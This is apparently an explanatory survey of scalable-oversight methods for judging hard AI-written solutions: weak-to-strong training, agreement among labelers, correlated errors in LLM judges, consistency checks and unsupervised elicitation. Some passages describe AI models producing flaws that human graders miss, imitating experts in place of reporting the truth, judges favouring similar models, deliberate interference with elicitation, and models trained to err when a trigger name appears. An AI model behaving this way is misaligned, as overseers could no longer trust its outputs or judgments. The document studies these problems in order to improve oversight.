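Recent work has relaxed some conditions for weak-to-strong gains, but it still requires a link between labeled and unlabeled cases. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations assumed the student had some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) or early stopping. It studies a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor, trained until it fits the labels completely. The student sees too few labeled cases to copy the supervisor exactly, which can filter out some of the supervisor's errors.

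A student can be much more accurate than its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple networks in which only the last layer learns. Under an extra assumption about randomness and for a particular kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error by a factor of 10 would cut the student's by a factor of about 100. Under other conditions, the student doesn't improve on the supervisor at all. The result is about average error over a whole population, so we can't infer from it how accurate the student is on a region where nobody could supply labels.

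Other results suggest that hard tasks are the least favorable for correcting weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that, on simple tasks, a student can improve on badly biased labels even with a mediocre representation. On intrinsically difficult tasks, training succeeds only if pretraining has already produced almost exactly the right concept and the labels are accurate. On these tasks, even a small systematic error by the supervisor can lead training permanently away from the right answer. A task that is difficult in this sense isn't necessarily difficult to check, but judging a subtle concept such as the validity of a research proof could plausibly be both.

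Checkable neighbours may not be necessary if the student already knows how to judge hard solutions. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak labels as a way to bring out a feature that the student acquired in pretraining, so the labels have to identify the right feature rather than teach it from nothing. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training can do this without erasing what the student knows about other tasks. But part of the student's advantage in this theory comes from keeping that other knowledge, which the specialized supervisor never had. Keeping it is different from being more accurate than the supervisor on the task's hardest cases.

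Even if the student has the right feature, the labels must distinguish it from the alternatives. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) considers a learner choosing among finitely many rules. If every case has some chance of getting a label, the labels will eventually reveal any disagreement between two rules. If some cases never get labels, learning can fail with as few as three candidate rules, even when infinitely many kinds of cases do get labels. The labeled cases need to reveal the distinctions on which we will later judge the learner. Expansion is one way to ensure this, because it makes any large set of mistakes on uncovered cases show up as disagreement on covered ones.

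### What superhuman solutions would need

The coverage theorem would apply to solutions that no person can judge only if the flaws in those solutions had counterparts among checkable ones. Suppose 10% of the wrong hard solutions contain a kind of mistake that never occurs in easier work. A student could approve all of that 10% without contradicting any covered label. The theorem allows for isolated groups only through q, which would have to be at least 10%. It therefore couldn't guarantee an error below 10%, however many easy solutions we labeled.

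The patterns would also need to mean the same thing in uncheckable solutions as in checkable ones. Swapping the order of two infinite sums is harmless in many textbook problems but gives a wrong answer in others. If the checkable solutions contained only harmless swaps, a student could learn that the step is always valid. The student would be robust and agree with the labels, but would still be wrong about the hard solutions where the swap fails.

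Suppose a student imitates experts instead of reporting the truth, and it approves a hard solution because an expert would miss the flaw. If that solution has a checkable neighbor whose flaw is visible, the student will reject the neighbor, and we can detect the inconsistency without knowing whether the hard solution is correct. But if the flawed solutions that fool experts resemble only correct checkable solutions, the imitator can be perfectly consistent. Robustness tests therefore help against imitation only when we have reason to believe that the neighbors share a true label.

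The AI model that writes the solutions can make checkable neighbours less likely. If its training rewards solutions that people approve, visible flaws become rarer and the remaining flaws are more likely to be ones that people miss. These flaws have the fewest recognizable counterparts in the trusted subset. Expansion measured on ordinary mistakes, such as a student's arithmetic slips, could therefore greatly overstate expansion for the mistakes that people miss.

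The assumption seems most believable when a solution is uncheckable only because of its length. A 1,000-page calculation may consist almost entirely of steps that also occur in short, checkable calculations. But a short proof built on an idea that nobody understands may have no checkable neighbours, even if some checkable proofs are close to it in length, topic and difficulty score.

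## Using agreement and consistency among unchecked answers

The slope limit and the expansion condition both extend what we know about checkable solutions to hard ones. We could instead collect several labels for each hard solution and compare them. If the labelers make mistakes independently, we can work out each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without any trusted labels.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

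Suppose three labelers mark all 3,000 hard solutions. We write +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", both for the truth Y and for the labels L₁, L₂ and L₃. If labeler i is accurate with probability pᵢ, then LᵢY is +1 with probability pᵢ and −1 otherwise, so its average is

rᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1.

A labeler's reliability is 1 if they are always right, 0 if they flip a coin and −1 if they are always wrong.

We can't calculate rᵢ directly because we don't know Y. But Y² is always 1, so L₁L₂ equals (L₁Y)(L₂Y). Now assume that each labeler has the same error rate on right and wrong solutions, and that the labelers' errors are independent given the truth. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

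E[L₁L₂] = r₁r₂, E[L₁L₃] = r₁r₃, E[L₂L₃] = r₂r₃.

We can observe the left-hand sides, since each is the rate at which two labelers agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Suppose they are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56. (The 0.48 means that labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the solutions and disagree on 26%.) Then

r₁² = (0.48 × 0.42) / 0.56 = 0.36,

so r₁ is 0.6, which makes r₂ 0.8 and r₃ 0.7. The labelers are therefore 80%, 90% and 85% accurate.

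The equations have a second solution, in which all three reliabilities are negative and the accuracies are 20%, 10% and 15%. Reversing every label and every true answer leaves the agreements unchanged, so we also have to assume that at least one labeler does better than chance.

We can use the reliabilities to estimate what fraction of the solutions are right, because E[L₁] = r₁E[Y]. If labeler 1 marks 56% of the hard solutions right, E[L₁] is 0.12 and E[Y] is 0.2, so 60% of the hard solutions are right. A solution that all three labelers mark right then has a 99.7% chance of being right.

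Dawid and Skene (1979) generalized this method by letting each labeler have different error rates on right and wrong solutions. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the truth from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the truth. Three labelers are still enough. Their marks can form eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers to match the seven unknowns (two error rates for each labeler and the share of right solutions). Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) later proved that, under general conditions, the frequencies determine the unknowns in such models, except for which class is which. This fails in special cases, such as when a labeler guesses.

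### When the labelers follow what looks convincing

The equations would be the same if Y stood for something other than the truth. Let C be +1 if a solution looks convincing and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose all three labelers base their marks on C, with independent errors. If 60% of the hard solutions look convincing, every combination of marks can be exactly as common as before. The equations again give 80%, 90% and 85%, but these are now how often each labeler's marks match C.

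Suppose C matches the truth for 70% of the hard solutions. The average of CY is then 0.4, and each reliability is multiplied by 0.4, so the labelers' real accuracies are 62%, 66% and 64%. Adding more labelers of the same kind doesn't help, because their majority vote approaches C, which is right only 70% of the time.

A fourth labeler would let us partly test independence, since six pairwise agreements would have to fit four reliabilities. For example, E[L₁L₂] · E[L₃L₄] would have to equal E[L₁L₃] · E[L₂L₄]. But labelers who all follow C pass this test too. The trusted subset may not reveal the problem either. If convincing and correct solutions are nearly the same among the checkable cases, the high accuracies will hold up against expert labels there.

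The method also overrates two labelers who share mistakes and underrates the independent one. Suppose the real accuracies are 80%, 90% and 85%, but labelers 2 and 3 are both wrong on 7.5% of the solutions instead of the 1.5% that independence implies. Their agreement rises from 0.56 to 0.80, and the equations give accuracies of about 75%, 98% and 92%.

Labelers' errors may not be independent even if the labelers share no bias. If some solutions are harder for everyone to judge, mistakes will cluster on those solutions.

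### Language models make the same mistakes

We might hope to get independent errors by using language models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how similar such models are. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would show. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

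In the same study, nine models judged answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). In weak-to-strong training across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved less when they resembled their supervisors.

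In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, when picking at random would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and more accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company.

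Several 2026 papers convert such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n labelers have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an error correlation of ρ = 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth. At that correlation, nine labelers count as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more labelers could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

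Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. On another task it did slightly better than the majority vote, but it never came close to what independent judges would achieve.

The newest models also seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges of product descriptions in online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

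| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models with varied prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These figures describe how much evidence a panel supplies but don't directly predict the accuracy of its majority vote. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members. But on a test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

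Mixing different kinds of model can make their votes more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and that adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of a GPT, Claude and Grok panel was still more accurate than that of the mixture (93.3% against 91.5%).

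However, a low average correlation doesn't necessarily mean that majority decisions are reliable. Hossain and colleagues also describe cases where errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, and the average correlation falls even as majority decisions get worse. They recommend using a small trusted set to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. We could do this for the 7,000 checkable solutions, but to apply the results to the 3,000 hard ones, we would have to assume that the models share mistakes in the same way there.

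### What a contradiction proves

Looking for contradictions among answers can reveal errors under weaker assumptions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for systems whose individual answers people can't verify. Each check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers, chosen so that whenever P holds, Q must hold for the true answers. If P holds but a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

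For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. We can apply this rule without knowing anything about football.

Chess programs are a good test because they play far better than people. Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero to evaluate positions before and after a change that can't affect who should win, such as rotating a board that has no pawns and where castling isn't possible. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluations of these positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Searching deliberately for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

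Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts and legal judgments. When GPT-4 estimated the chance that something would happen and the chance that it wouldn't, the two estimates added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100% in 11% of cases. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

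In our example, suppose two hard solutions give different answers to a problem that has only one correct answer. If the graders approve both, at least one label is wrong. If they do this for 300 separate pairs, at least 300 of the 3,000 labels are wrong, so the graders' accuracy on hard solutions is at most 90%. This narrows the identified range without an extrapolation assumption. But the pairs don't raise the lower limit, because both solutions in every pair could be wrong.

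Fluri and colleagues point out that passing a consistency check doesn't show an absence of errors. A grader who rejects every solution will never approve two contradictory answers, and someone who consistently applies a false theorem may never contradict himself.

Consistency can still be useful as indirect evidence of accuracy. In a follow-up on language-model forecasters, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But using consistency to judge solutions to hard problems would require assuming that the same relationship holds there.

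The relationship could also weaken if we train a model to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of cases where the two probabilities were far from adding up to 100% fell from 11% to 3%, but the share where forecasts for reworded questions differed widely rose from 12.5% to 17%. They call this a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others.

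### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Unsupervised elicitation turns consistency from a test into a way of producing labels. It tries to bring out what a model has already learned, without giving it any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels with two properties. The model should be able to predict each label from all the others, and the labels shouldn't contradict each other. The score of a set of labels is

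U = α · Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled cases) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of case xᵢ, the model supplies the probabilities and α sets how much predictability counts. Without the second term, giving every case the same label could score very well.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few cases, typically eight.
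2. Pick another case and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Repair contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which gets smaller as the search continues.

The algorithm can change a case's label later, so it can recover from bad random labels at the start. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

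A model trained on its own labels was almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels. It scored 77.0% compared with 78.1% on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues also looked for a task that models do much better than people. They paired blog posts by men with blog posts by women, and the task was to pick the one written by a man. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs. The unsupervised method reached 80%, about the same as training on the true answers. The method brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden, although the human figure comes from a small sample.

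Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method couldn't solve. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and made pairs in which only one poem did. They asked the model which poem in each pair was better, without telling it about this preference. The method did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts already "salient" (prominent) in the model.

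The opposite problem may be more serious for hard solutions, because the score rewards any concept that makes the labels predictable. "An expert would find this convincing" may be such a concept, and labels based on it could pass every contradiction check we know how to write. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier objection to contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activations that gives a statement and its opposite confident, opposite scores. The objection is that other prominent features can meet this condition as well as truth does. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a way to address this, but predictability alone doesn't distinguish truth from another prominent concept.

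The method also showed signs of weakness on mathematics. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy because truth is often the most prominent feature, the data contain similar numbers of true and false cases, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages and used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

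They tested two main kinds of method. Prompting methods involve asking the model whether a claim is true, sometimes after showing it examples it labeled itself in earlier rounds. The researchers used this "bootstrapped" version instead of the search by Wen and colleagues because earlier work had found that it gave similar accuracy with much less compute. Probes are simple rules that calculate a truth score from the model's internal activations. Some probes used only unlabeled hard cases, through contrast-consistent search or by finding the direction in which opposite statements differ most. Another used only labels for easy cases, which were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

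**Features more prominent than truth.** Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a task in which the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When they added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Giving one solution unusual punctuation instead changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and changing its tense moved most of them by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion does more damage because it is more prominent to the model.

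Similar confusion appeared with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of one type of probe gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

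**Unequal numbers of true and false cases.** Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets of mathematics solutions with different shares of correct ones. The main unsupervised probes did significantly worse when every solution was correct, but as well as or better than usual when every solution was wrong, which the researchers hadn't expected. In another test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe that used easy labels alone scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

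We could easily face this problem with the hard solutions, because we don't know even roughly what fraction of them the AI model got right.

A model should give middling scores to questions that are too difficult or ambiguous for it. To simulate such questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no objective answer. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This "relative confidence" would be close to 100% if the political claims all got similar middling scores, and 50% if both groups had the same distribution of scores. Every unsupervised and easy-label method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. A confident score on a hard solution may therefore be weak evidence that the model can judge it.

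Canavan and colleagues tested models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning step by step, and didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. They acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is artificial. But they also didn't consider an AI system that deliberately interferes with elicitation, which could make the results worse.

### Adding labels from easy cases

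Canavan and colleagues hoped that easy labels could fix some of these problems. Unlabeled hard cases might reveal several prominent concepts, and labeled easy cases could then help exclude the wrong ones. To try this, they trained single probes to satisfy contrast-consistent search on hard cases while also matching the labels on easy ones. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy labels. For comparison, they built ensembles that used no labels and weighted each probe by whether it tended to agree with the others.

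These methods sometimes did better than the originals, and the ensembles were more robust to some misleading features, but none was reliable across all three tests. On the computer commands, adding easy labels to the unsupervised methods didn't raise any of them above 0.75 when nearly all the training sequences were safe, although the easy labels alone had reached 0.87 with the larger model. None of the combinations fixed the overconfidence on political claims, and one ensemble also became worse at ranking the mathematics solutions.

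Easy labels can rule out a probe that follows a misleading feature only if that feature and the truth differ in some easy cases. Statements about which number is larger don't mention professors' opinions, so they can't teach a probe to ignore them. For the 10,000 solutions, we should therefore include in the trusted subset checkable solutions that look convincing but are wrong, and ones that look doubtful but are right. This could rule out a probe that follows polished writing or an expert's endorsement, but not one that imitates careful experts, for the reason given earlier.

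Canavan and colleagues warn that if such a method fails on hard solutions, we may not notice, because people most need unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

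## Testing the extrapolation on hard cases whose answers are known

Every way of extending a correction to the hard cases relies on an assumption that the trusted labels can't confirm. We can still use a hidden-answer test to learn how well a method extrapolates. We withhold the answers to the harder checkable cases, fit the correction on the easier ones, and score it against the withheld answers.

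### How to run the test

1. Choose a difficulty measure before looking at any results. It should reflect how hard a case is for people to check, since that is what creates the real gap.
2. Pick a cut and withhold every trusted label above it, including any that would help us choose settings or decide when to stop training.
3. Fit the correction with the trusted labels below the cut, plus whatever would really be available above it, such as the texts and the weak labels.
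4. Score the correction above the cut, in narrow bands of difficulty.
5. Move the cut and repeat, keeping the number of training labels the same.
6. Plot the error against the distance from the cut.

For the 10,000 solutions, the real gap runs from difficulty 0.7 to 1, so the test should cover distances up to 0.3. A cut at 0.4 does this. The table shows how two invented corrections might perform above that cut, alongside the weak labels' error rate in our running example.

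| Difficulty | Average distance from the cut | Weak labels | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 8.6% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.15 | 9.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 9.7% | 5% | 15% |

Correction A has a flat curve. Its error doesn't grow over the distances we need, which gives us some reason to expect about 5% on the hard solutions as well, or 150 mistakes in 3,000. (A flat curve is only good news if it is also low. A correction that is wrong 40% of the time at every distance has a flat curve too.)

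Correction B's error rises with distance from the labeled cases. If it rises the same way beyond 0.7, its average error on the hard solutions will be about 10%. In this test, B stops improving on the weak labels at a distance of about 0.13, so we should be reluctant to use it further out, even though it looks excellent right next to the cut.

The 500 trusted labels are too few to draw these curves. Each band contains about 71 of them, so an error rate of 5% has a margin of about 5 points, and we could hardly tell A from B in the middle band. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 460 labels per band. Experts can supply them because they can check all these solutions.

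The curve may also rise because harder solutions are harder to judge, even for a correction trained on them. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies training on deductive-reasoning problems, defines a "generalization gap" as accuracy at the difficulties used in training minus accuracy at greater difficulties. It also reports that accuracy generally fell with difficulty before any of this training, so some gap would remain even if everything the model learned carried over perfectly. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of poor extrapolation, we can keep scoring the same band, say 0.6 to 0.7, while lowering the cut from 0.6 to 0.3. We should also compare the result with a correction that had trusted labels from that band.

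### Early results

The best-known experiment trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on true labels and had it label new cases. They then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, and compared this student with an identical model trained on true labels. Their score is the share of the gap that the student closes:

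gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the model trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The supervisor in this experiment labels hard cases as well as easy ones, so there is no difficulty cutoff. The experiment tests whether a student can do better than the unreliable labels it is trained on, as we would hope a model trained on the graders' marks for all 10,000 solutions would.

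How much of the gap students recovered depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. This task is probably the most similar to judging open-ended work.

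Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which makes the final scores more believable. They also found that results improved significantly when they stopped training at the best point, as judged by the true labels. Nobody can do this for cases without true labels, so a test that allows it will produce scores that are too high.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran a more direct test of easy-to-hard generalization. They gave models correct answers to easy questions only, and then scored them on hard questions. Their measure is

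supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained),

where all three numbers are accuracies on the hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and general-knowledge trivia. The researchers separated easy from hard using six human measures, such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps, and one measure based on models. When Llama 2 70B saw eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, it recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every human measure.

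The researchers also tried a larger difficulty gap, with college science questions as the test. Examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the performance gap, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. They conclude that performance may begin to decline when the difficulty gap is large enough.

Another of their results supports using a few reliable easy labels instead of many doubtful hard ones. They added errors to the training labels for high-school and college questions, at twice the rate for college. Once the error rates reached 10% for high-school labels and 20% for college labels, training on the high-school labels gave better accuracy on college questions than training on the college labels.

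Correcting labels requires judging solutions rather than writing them, and judging may carry over better to harder problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used these judges on levels 4 and 5. They had another model write many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each solution's vote by the judge's score worked better than counting votes equally, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems.

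The judges helped much less when their scores served as training rewards. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9% with one set of training data and from 14.9% to 16.0% with another. The published accuracies imply that the test contained about 262 hard problems, so these gains are roughly seven and three problems. Accuracy on easy problems rose by 17 and 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' headline figure of 34.0% for the whole test therefore mostly reflects progress on the kind of problems that people had labeled.

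One of their comparisons suggests that relying on such judges can reduce accuracy. Iterative DPO, which trains a model to prefer its better-rated solutions, reached 16.0% on hard problems when it trained on easy ones. When the researchers added hard problems, for which the judge was the only source of rewards, accuracy fell to 10.7%, below the model's starting accuracy. A different method, PPO, reached 16.0% with the hard problems included, so the drop isn't inevitable. Sun and colleagues also picked the best version of each trained model by its accuracy on validation problems from all five difficulty levels, so answers to hard problems may have influenced the choice.

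The benefits were similar in programming. A judge trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 out of 100.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested an even harder kind of transfer in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In one of the 12 datasets, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when Bob was in the prompt. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations for the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in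 the prompt, where the models' own answers were unreliable.

The best type of probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 53% on the same questions, and the ceiling was 87%, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Knowledge of the right answer seems to remain in a model's middle layers even when the model gives a wrong answer, although probes on later layers sometimes matched the wrong answer instead. Probes trained without labels did worse when their training data included the hard questions and Bob's prompts than when it contained only Alice's easy questions. For one of them, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

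The percentage of the gap recovered becomes unreliable when the gap between floor and ceiling accuracy is small. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 89% and the ceiling was 93%, and the percentage recovered ranged from −93% to −843% depending on the probe. Reporting the underlying accuracies as well is better.

### Transfer that fades with distance

Most of these experiments compared one easy group with one hard group. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used ten groups, which is much closer to plotting error against distance. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and logical reasoning. They then estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version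 they used,

Pr(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the ability of the model and βᵢ is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

The researchers sorted each set into ten equal bins by difficulty, trained a model on one bin at a time, and measured how much its accuracy on the other nine changed. They repeated this with seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Training helped most in bins next to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training sometimes made the model less accurate. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

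The results also varied between question sets. Training on any bin of ARC, a set of school science questions, had almost no effect on the other bins. On school mathematics, Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but Llama models mostly didn't.

Training on weak labels can also fail when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor learned to classify ordinary photographs and then labeled corrupted ones for the student. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. Similarly, our graders' experience with easier solutions may not prepare them for the hard ones.

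Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, which trains the student on labels from several supervisors, starting with cases where they all agree, and gradually learns how much weight to give each supervisor. They report that RAVEN did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data, and that it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. But it starts from agreement, which is weak evidence that a label is correct if the supervisors share mistakes.

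*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found the same fading in programming tasks. It compares training methods at five distances from the training problems. Reinforcement learning gave better results than training on example solutions at short distances, but every method gave limited improvement at long distances. The pattern was the same with 64 training problems as with 256, and it also appeared on problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The main analysis used a single model, so other models may not show the same pattern.

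### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer from easy to hard questions. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, and Sun and colleagues used the levels assigned to competition problems. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures hardly correlate with difficulty for models. The two highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in school mathematics. On a broad set of exam questions, those with longer answers were slightly easier for models.

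A group of questions that people find hard can therefore include many that models find easy. A model trained on questions that are easy for people may do well on such a group without having learned to answer any questions that are hard for models.

Human difficulty is still the right measure for placing the cut, but the correction's errors above the cut may depend on what is hard for the model. We should therefore also report these errors separately for solutions that are easy for models and those that are hard for them. Otherwise, good results on the easy solutions could hide poor results on the hard ones.

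The studies also measure success differently. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on hard questions before training, 71% after training on hard questions, and 70.8% after training on easy ones. Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 80% of the gap. Kordi and colleagues, who compare only with the untrained model, would report a gain of only 0.8 points. The near-zero results on ARC may therefore mean that the models had little to gain from any training, rather than that the training failed to transfer.

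This can't explain why training sometimes made a model worse, but the training method might. Hase and colleagues mainly put a few examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter over five passes through the training questions. One bin of ARC contains only about 117 questions, so the models may have lost some general ability while fitting them. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that training on one bin at a time doesn't show how training on a mix of difficulties would work.

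What the student learns from its supervisor matters as well. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used a model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition. Training it to imitate a smaller model, which had reached 51.3% through reinforcement learning, dragged it down to about 50%. Feng and colleagues then compared the smaller model with an earlier version of itself, from before the reinforcement learning. For each possible response y, they calculated

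shift(y) = log Pr_after(y) − log Pr_before(y),

which is positive if reinforcement learning had made the response more likely. Training the larger model to favor responses with a positive shift raised its score to 63.1%. A model trained on weak labels may therefore do better if it can learn what improved its supervisor without copying the supervisor's limits. However, a program could check the answers in the smaller model's reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show how to learn from labels that nobody can check.

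The size of the gap in difficulty may be the most important difference. Hase and colleagues saw a decline when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade examples, and Kordi and colleagues agree that this is consistent with their results. Comparing only "easy" with "hard" can average over many small gaps and hide what happens at the largest ones.

| Study | Who or what defines difficulty | What learns from easy cases | Main result |
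|---|---|---|---|
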